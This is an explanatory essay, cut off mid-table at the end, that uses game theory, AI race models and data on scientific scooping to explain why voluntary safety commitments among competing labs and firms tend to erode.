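# Why voluntary safety commitments among rivals weaken under competition in technical fields

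## What these commitments promise, and what a rival gains by breaking one

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. Semafor reported that one of its executives had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic's promise was a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise of restraint that the law neither requires nor enforces. Scientists and firms have made such promises about nuclear fission, genetic engineering, chemical plants and AI, often while competing for the same discovery or market. Some lasted, but many did not.

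Voluntary safety commitments take four forms. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of work, usually for a stated time. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Under a publication embargo, the parties continue the work but withhold the results, as American physicists did from 1940 with papers on uranium fission. An industry code is a safety standard that firms in one industry write and apply to themselves, such as Responsible Care, which American chemical makers adopted in 1988. An if-then commitment is a promise to add safeguards or stop once a technology reaches a stated level of danger. Anthropic made one in its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research center GovAI, the company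 promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

One party can make any of these promises alone. In a collective commitment, several rivals make a promise together, or one makes it on condition that the others match it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, 16 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and possibly to halt development if they could not stay within them. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter issue from the month of the summit, called such policies "voluntary and unenforceable."

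A commitment can erode, or weaken, in four ways. In an open breach, a signer does what it promised not to do without hiding it. In quiet non-compliance, it stays in the agreement but skips the burdensome part. In rewriting, it changes the text to permit what it now wants to do. Finally, people who never signed may do the work themselves, so the danger is no smaller even though every signer has kept its promise. Observers can disagree about which of these has occurred. Anthropic (2026) described its February change as a revision of a document it had always meant to revise, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word.

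### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what a party gains by breaking a promise. Suppose two rivals, A and B, have agreed to hold back. Each now decides whether to keep the agreement or break it, without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, in arbitrary units.

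In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, yet both lose if both break it:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking in either case, and so does B, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not help. A party that is certain of its rival's good faith still gains 2 by cheating. (That is the result for a single encounter; rivals who expect to deal with each other again have more to weigh.)

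An assurance game differs in one number. Breaking alone now pays 2 instead of 5:

| Assurance game | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A breaks | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each party now prefers to keep the agreement if it expects the other to keep it. If A thinks B will keep it with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from keeping and 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, from breaking. Keeping is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or when p is at least one half. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both keep the agreement and one in which both break it, because in either case neither party can gain by changing course alone. The game is also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, and it is a kind of coordination game. A party breaks the agreement because it fears the other is about to, and reliable information about the other can remove that fear.

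### Which table describes the AI race

People who disagree about whether AI developers could hold back together largely disagree about which of these tables describes the developers' situation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be extremely unstable, because a side that fell months behind might stay behind for good and each side could break out of an agreement too easily. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the view Ash was criticizing, building superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that honors a ban has nothing to retaliate with. He concluded that deterrence would not work unless the chance of catastrophe were well above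 50 percent.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes both men and rejects their conclusion using a small model. In it, W is the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, and the other side loses the same amount. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides suffer a loss of D, and q is the chance of that. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is more than zero only when q is below W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and an assurance game above it, where the expected loss from disaster exceeds the expected gain from winning. If D equals W, the threshold is 50 percent, which is roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if D is 9 times W, and to 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

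The algebra is right, but the threshold shows less than it seems to. Above it, a party would pause if it were sure its rival would too. A party that is unsure must also consider what it would lose by pausing while the rival builds. On the essay's own payoffs, it gains by pausing only if it puts the probability that the rival will pause above (1 − q)W/(qD). If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and its chance is just over 10 percent, the party must be nearly certain that the rival will pause. At a 20 percent chance, the required confidence falls to about 44 percent. According to the essay, "the hard part is verification and assurance", and these figures suggest how hard that is near the threshold.

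The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, published a more general test in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). The paper models two countries that each develop AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a probability x of arriving first, where x is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. Accelerating while the rival stays at the baseline therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma; if it is smaller, they are in an assurance game.

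Suppose the first to arrive gets 10, the second gets 2, and a careful country facing a hasty one has a one in four chance of arriving first. The gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8, or 2. With a shared cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever it believes. With a shared cost of 3, each prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence it needs is the gain divided by the cost, here two thirds. In this model, a larger hazard can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and increasing the hazard further lowers the amount of trust the parties need.

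Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the hazard deters nobody. In his model, two states decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work, and the state that comes second gets almost nothing. If the first mover's system causes a global catastrophe, both states suffer it. Each state therefore faces the same harm from a catastrophe whether it moves first or second, so that harm does not affect its choice. A later version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), adds that a more damaging catastrophe does not change the point at which the rivals start to race, but widens the range of conditions in which they race at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that firms also race at an expected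 loss once the number of competitors passes a critical size.

Tan's result differs from the RAND model's because the two compare acceleration with different alternatives. In the RAND model, as in Tan's analysis, the shared cost c does not affect a country's choice if its rival accelerates. The country bears c either way, so it may as well accelerate to improve its chance of arriving first. The cost affects the choice only if the rival holds back, because the country would then cause the danger by accelerating. Tan compares being first with being second and leaves out joint restraint. His result correctly describes what a state does once it has given up on its rival holding back, but it does not show that the state must give up.

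Neither table covers deadlock, game theorists' term for a situation in which both rivals do better if they both race than if they both hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. Once the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. Slowing to speed g costs a firm (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth if its rival slows too, and (1 − g)α if it slows alone. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, compares with these two amounts. If the risk is below the smaller amount, the firms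 are in deadlock and have no agreement worth making, although the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. If the risk is between the two amounts, racing and restraint are both stable, as in an assurance game. If it is above the larger amount, universal racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, the risk is 0.9, which falls in the middle range between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off if both slowed. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the outset. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep a race going. This version of the model has no prisoner's dilemma because each firm sees the other's speed immediately and can respond.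 When firms can hide their progress until release, agreements that both would prefer can fail.

### The prize, the hazard and beliefs about rivals

Which game the parties are in therefore depends on quantities that someone could in principle estimate. One is the size of the prize, whose effect depends on what the parties have agreed to do. In the LessWrong essay, keeping the agreement means that nobody builds superintelligence, so the harm of coming second doesn't affect whether a party would cheat on a rival it trusted. In the RAND model, keeping the agreement means proceeding more carefully, and one country still arrives first, so a wider gap between first and second place increases the temptation to cheat. The same rivals can thus be in different games under a moratorium and under a safety standard for continued work.

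The shared hazard gives rivals a reason to keep their commitments, though it is easy to overlook when it builds up slowly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which unsafe development pays more than safe development in every round, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 each. Two unsafe players can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not wipe them out. Once that risk passes about 13 percent, joint safety is worth more, but the unsafe choice remains tempting in each round.

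Rivals may also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions in the model, both states race, both pause, or each waits for assurance from the other. Under another, the leader prefers to pause but the laggard prefers to race because it sees a small chance to overtake. The two tables above don't cover that case because they treat the parties alike. Roussel and colleagues also point out that states act on the danger they perceive, so two governments with the same evidence but different fears may weigh racing and pausing differently.

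Even when both sides fear disaster, their beliefs about each other can determine whether they race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, but they give an example in which a state would still build. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, an outcome it regards as equally bad. A state concerned only with its own survival would build. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 percent, the same reasoning would favor holding back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier model, where stopping is permanent and firms suspect that a rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate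 trust, stopping at once and racing to the end are both equilibria. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

Company leaders' public statements are weak evidence of which table describes their firms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced a question at Davos in January 2026 about whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But joint restraint scores 3 and joint breach scores 1 in both tables, so a leader in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely give the same answer. The tables differ in what a party does once it is sure the others will hold back, and neither man had to make that choice when he answered.

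A public promise can change the payoffs if breaking it brings a penalty. Katzke and Futerman class such a promise as a relatively weak device, which works because a party that goes back on it loses credibility. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a breach would have to lower the offender's payoff by more than 2 to make keeping the promise the better choice whatever the rival does. In the assurance game, a penalty of more than 1 would be enough. The Center for AI Safety said that companies can violate their AI commitments without serious repercussions. One reader of its newsletter, who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries, replied that a company that abandons one looks untrustworthy to regulators and employees, and may face claims that it misled customers or shareholders. Both may be right about different promises. But nothing makes these penalties grow with the prize, so a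 penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking a promise in one year may fall well short of it a few years later.

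## The reward for being first

The temptation to break a commitment grows with the value of being first and with how much a delay reduces the chance of being first. Both are easiest to measure in science, where people compete for credit and many believe the first to publish a discovery gets nearly all of it.

### What scientists lose by coming second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to scientists when a rival publishes first, or "scoops" them. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals in the field require authors to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the archive keeps it hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had deposited the same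 or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

In one case, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its molecular structure a week before Leiden did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

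Scientists who lost a race to publish usually lost some recognition, but far from all of it. Scooped papers were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations, or about 44 percent of the two papers' combined total. Later work by scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations, and 34 percent fewer if they were novices. Hill and Stein found the winners hard to predict from the teams' records, which makes it less likely that the losers were simply weaker teams.

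Most of the citation gap comes from where the papers appeared. Among papers in the same journal, the gap is 4 percent. Top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper submitted after the rival paper came out, though they did accept some that were already well into review by then. A delay of a few weeks can therefore hurt a team badly if its rival is about to publish, but make almost no difference if the rival is a year away.

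Scientists fear much heavier losses than these. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication. The actual rate in the archive's records was 3 percent. The respondents also expected a scooped paper to get 59 percent fewer citations than the winner's. Multiplying each chance by its penalty gives a feared loss of about 16 percent of a paper's citations and an actual loss of about 0.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about a hypothetical paper, but respondents were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared their answers with only the most similar real cases. A scientist deciding whether to wait acts on the feared loss, so a promise to hold back has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

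When crystallographers were few, an informal honor system discouraged them from starting on a protein that a colleague was already studying. According to Hill and Stein, the system broke down as the field grew and became more competitive.

### Whether competition makes work less careful

A team can also respond to a rival by working faster and checking less. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for this in the same archive, which records how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated each protein's potential, meaning the citations a scientist could have expected from its known features before starting work. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, using 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories.

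Teams raced to solve about 10 percent of the high-potential proteins, compared with 6 percent of the others. They finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner than the others, on projects that typically took 21 months from data collection to deposit. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, and much of the gap remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead researcher. They also used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These are publicly funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the archive, and they publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. They spent slightly more time, rather than less, on promising proteins. The quality of their structures still fell somewhat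 as potential rose, either because the proteins were harder or because the groups cared a little about credit too. Subtracting that decline leaves a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition and consider a cautious estimate.

An experiment supports their reading. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that another team was very likely doing similar work expected to finish in 11 months, while those told they were probably alone expected to take 17. The prospect of competition reduced the quality checks they planned by only 3.4 percent, although scientists may be more willing to admit to hurrying than to skipping a check. When Hill and Stein extended the survey to more than 8,000 researchers in ten fields, the effects were mostly in the same direction.

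A poor protein structure endangers nobody, and later teams recovered most of the lost quality. They usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. With a dangerous technology, there may be no chance to repeat the work. The study's more worrying finding here is that researchers hurried most on the problems their field considered most important.

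### A race between two laboratories

Firms compete for revenue more than for credit, and a firm's haste can endanger its rivals as well as itself. Suppose two equal labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each wins half the time. A lab that alone cuts corners wins 80 percent of the time. Each lab that cuts corners also adds d to the chance of a shared disaster that destroys the prize. If d is 10 percentage points, the expected payoffs are:

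| d = 10 points | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| A cuts corners | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

When only A cuts corners, the prize survives 90 percent of the time, so A expects 0.9 × 80, or 72, and B expects 0.9 × 20, or 18. When both cut corners, their odds are even again and the prize survives 80 percent of the time, so each expects 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting corners raises a competitor's expected value from 50 to 72 if its rival is careful, and from 18 to 40 if its rival cuts corners too.

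More danger does not deter the labs until there is a great deal of it. Against a careful rival, a lab gains by cutting corners as long as 80(1 − d) is more than 50. Against a hasty rival, it gains as long as 50(1 − 2d) is more than 20(1 − d). Both conditions hold until d reaches 37.5 points. Just below that level, the two labs together create a 75 percent chance of disaster, and each expects about 12.5 when it could have had 50. (The example adds the two labs' risks together. If the risks were independent, cutting corners would still pay against a hasty rival until d reached 60 points, so between 37.5 and 60 the labs would be in an assurance game.)

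These conditions depend on how much haste improves a lab's chance of winning. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because the disaster destroys exactly what the labs are competing for. If a lab that alone cuts corners wins with probability p, both labs cut corners until d reaches 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is 9 percentage points if haste raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, and 47 points if it raises it to 95 percent. Early in a research program, a month of safety tests seldom decides who finishes first, since luck and later work can easily outweigh it. When two labs are weeks away from the same result, that month may decide who wins. Labs will accept the most danger at that point, because caution most reduces their chance of winning.

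A larger prize does matter if the labs have something else to lose. If each also owns a business worth 100 that would survive losing the race but not the disaster, the cutoff falls from 37.5 points to 16.7. If the prize then grows to 1,000, the cutoff rises to 33.3. An established company therefore has more reason to be careful than a start-up with nothing else at stake, but this difference shrinks as the prize grows.

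### Close rivals and crowded races

The example fixes how much speed a hasty lab gains, but in a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, each team chooses its own level of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends the model. A team's safety level, s, runs from 0 to 1 and is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. "Enmity", e, is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

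Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore stays behind only if Δ is at least es. To stay ahead, the leader can have a safety level of at most Δ/e. A lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.1 when enmity is 1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster, and a safety level of 0.4 when enmity is 0.25.

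In this model, danger comes from close races. A team with a long lead can be careful even when it is about to make the discovery, but adding teams makes a long lead less likely. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing rivals' positions can raise the danger. Under the same assumptions, if two teams must choose their safety levels without knowing either team's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent instead of 67 percent. Teams that learn they are evenly matched cut safety almost to nothing, and the extra caution of teams with comfortable leads does not make up for it. Reliable information helps in an assurance game because a party learns whether its rival is keeping an agreement. In this model there is no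 agreement, and the teams learn how close the race is. An inspector who checks for compliance may well reveal that too.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of them on speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings the discovery forward, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on whether there are enough firms that they race at an expected loss.

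Firms race at an expected loss because, like the states in Tan's model, they would suffer a catastrophe whoever caused it. Wioletta Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, said in an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Suppose two firms are racing, with a 60 percent chance of a disaster that would cost everyone 100. A third firm that stays out expects to lose 60. If it joins, it has a one in three chance at a prize of 100, which exists only if there is no disaster. Its expected loss then falls to about 47 if joining doesn't change the risk. Joining is better unless it pushes the chance of disaster above 70 percent. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggested that such incentives help explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing heavily in the race. A rule for the whole industry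 would reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

The model also gives some reason to hope that voluntary commitments can work. If one firm can convincingly commit to being more careful, its competitors should slow down too, though another model suggests they would not slow down very much.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

A lab has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would want. It hopes to take the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the two. His model has three labs and covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a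 fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. Only one lab wins the prize, finishing earlier improves a lab's odds, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

| Three labs | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
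| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the single share that would maximize the labs' combined payoff. That share is 0.06 percent, which is close to a halt, and the labs reach the end only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, most of the benefit disappears.

Gan compares these cases by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce danger to be worthwhile. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which for small risks is almost the same as the probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a month's delay must lower the hazard by 0.25 points to offset the loss from receiving the payoff a month later. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so it would require three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. Delay also lowers its odds of winning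 the prize, which adds another 7.5 points to the requirement. A racing lab therefore refuses a month's delay unless it lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times what the common rule requires.

Removing the reward for being first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39 percent if each lab already has to count all the hazard it adds. The order matters because the reward and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the reward. Averaged over both orders, the reward accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

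These percentages depend heavily on Gan's inputs. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed how much a head start helps a lab instead of measuring it, choosing the value that would make racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research. With that value, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize.

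No value of a head start makes 50 percent a stable choice if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. With the original value, the labs then race at the model's upper limit of 95 percent. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and indifference to others' losses then push the labs past 50 percent even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though he argues that the risk from full-speed development should be higher than such general estimates. The survey figures would still support the conclusion that labs would race, but not that the prize is the main reason.

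One lab's promise to slow down achieves little in this model. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, an improvement about a quarter as large as under the common rule. Gan's formula implies that the careful lab's own chance of winning drops from one in three to about 1 percent. If the prize is small enough, the rivals even speed up slightly when one lab slows a little. Gan's labs set one speed for the whole period, however, so they cannot adjust to each other's moves as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

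More safety work does not remove the incentive to race either. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they would use some of the added safety to race faster, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

### People and language models in a simulated race

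These models assume that developers calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave. In each round, paired players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. After five rounds, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100, while a single round paid at most 2.4. But every unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

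The experimenters had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60 percent. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, did not predict the player's choices either.

They then searched 2,888 choices by 338 people for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, with 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds in the most detailed analyses. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the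 estimated effect was slightly reversed. The experimenters found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

The game's rules may partly explain the effect of falling behind. Only the winner could lose everything, so a player who was behind risked nothing by unsafe development unless it brought them level or put them ahead. A trailing AI company would have no such protection from a disaster that struck everyone. The copying of a rival's last move is harder to attribute to the rules, because unsafe development earned 1.4 more per round whichever move the rival made. If the copying is real, one breach could spread among parties who would otherwise have kept their word.

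Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the experiment with seven language models and added races with three to five players. The models played differently. Even some with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded quite differently to the level of risk, their rivals' moves and their own position. Adding players did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe play. Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models could follow the game, and found that a model could recall the rules well yet lose track of the race or miscalculate the expected payoffs. Changing the answer format could change later choices even when the rules stayed the same. The results are therefore weak evidence about how companies would race, and neither confirm nor refute the theory that more competitors bring more danger.

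### When waiting pays

Being second can also be an advantage, because a firm that waits can see what goes wrong with its rival's product and then build a better one. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled firms deciding when to deploy AI under safety risk in *AI Safety and Competition*. If the first mover gains an advantage, competition can lead firms to deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike. But firms may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experiments without bearing the cost.

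Structural biologists learn from rivals who publish first. Hill and Stein found that teams scooped before they had finished spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams scooped after depositing their structures. The teams scooped earlier also tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and they built on the winner's results more often.

Coming second in structural biology also brings a fair share of the credit, and dividing the prize similarly would change the race between the two labs. Suppose the winner gets 56 and the loser 44, the same split as the citations. If only one lab cuts corners, it still wins 80 percent of the time, but it now expects 53.6 before counting the risk of disaster, against 50 if both labs are careful. Cutting corners stops being worthwhile once it adds 6.7 percentage points of risk, compared with 37.5 when the winner took everything.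 With the original 10 points of added risk, both labs would be careful.

Waiting offers less protection against a shared hazard. A firm can learn from a rival's faulty product if the fault harms only the rival and its customers, but not from a disaster that destroys its own business as well. The advantage of going second also disappears if the first firm can use its lead to shut out everyone else, as many people expect the first firm with superintelligence could.

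Rivals or institutions can try to make second place more rewarding. Some scientific journals now offer a grace period during which they will still consider a scooped paper. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every advance in capability immediately, because no lab could get ahead. He notes that in practice labs publish after delays and keep some research private, and that what they publish informs foreign competitors.

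Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", under which AI firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that all the firms valued as highly as their own profits, enmity in the Armstrong model would fall by half, and a leader with the same lead could choose twice the level of safety, up to the maximum. They found that firms would benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, especially when the race was most dangerous, and would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. But they acknowledge that a winner with profits that large might also have the power to disrupt any legal attempt to make it pay.

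## When repeated dealings sustain restraint, and why the end of a race undoes it

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two rivals meet once, and each does better by breaking the agreement. Real rivals usually deal with each other for years. A company that breaks a promise this year can expect its competitors to abandon theirs next year, and it may lose more from that than it gained from the breach. Economists use this reasoning to explain how firms that fix prices illegally keep their agreements even though they cannot enforce them in court.

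### The condition for restraint

Suppose the two rivals play the same game in every period, with no set end. Each keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later period. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let T be a party's payoff in a period when it alone breaks the agreement, R its payoff when both keep it, and P its payoff when both break it. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a party gives the next period's payoff relative to this period's.

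A party that keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ). A party that breaks it gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. At 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it is worth about 5.7, so the agreement fails.

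Meeting the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each party expects the other to break the agreement in every period, both will, and neither can gain by changing course alone. Above the threshold, the repeated game therefore resembles an assurance game, in which each party will keep its word only if it believes the other will too.

The condition is harder to meet when there are more rivals. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on price-fixing, gives the standard example of a cartel whose n members share a monopoly profit equally. A member that cheats can take nearly the whole market for one period, after which competition eliminates everyone's profit. The cartel holds together only if its members' discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

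### A larger prize, an approaching end and slow detection

If the payoff from breaking the agreement alone rises from 5 to 21 while the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The size of the payoffs matters only relative to what the parties expect later. If every payoff doubled permanently, the threshold would stay at 0.5. If every payoff doubled for one period only, a breach in that period would gain 4 instead of 2, the loss from later punishment would stay the same, and the threshold would rise to about 0.67. A steadily growing market therefore makes restraint easier, but a single breakthrough that concentrates the value in one moment makes it harder.

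The threat of punishment also deters less if the contest may end before anyone can carry it out. If the contest has a chance h of ending after each period, a party should multiply its discount factor by 1 − h. With a discount factor of 0.95 and T = 5, restraint holds until the chance of ending passes 47 percent per period. With T = 21, it holds only until that chance passes 5 percent. In a race to a discovery, the prize and the chance that the race is about to end tend to grow together.

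A known end is worse. In the last period there is no future cooperation to lose, so both parties break the agreement. They can foresee this in the second-to-last period, so they have nothing to lose then either, and the reasoning runs back to the start. The same logic applies to an agreement that everyone expects to collapse by a particular date. Uncertainty about when the discovery will come thus helps to hold rivals to their promises, and a confident forecast that they all share could weaken them. (In an assurance game, the agreement can survive to the last period because neither party wants to break it alone.)

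Breaking the agreement may also win the contest outright and so end it. At a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the agreement forever is worth 60. A party that could win a prize worth more than 60 by breaking it would do so regardless of how its rival reacted.

Secrecy delays the punishment. If a party can hide a breach for k periods, it collects T in each of them before the rival responds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). At a discount factor of 0.9 and T = 5, the agreement can tolerate six hidden periods, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48. The prize again makes a large difference:

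| | T = 5 | T = 21 |
|---|---|---|
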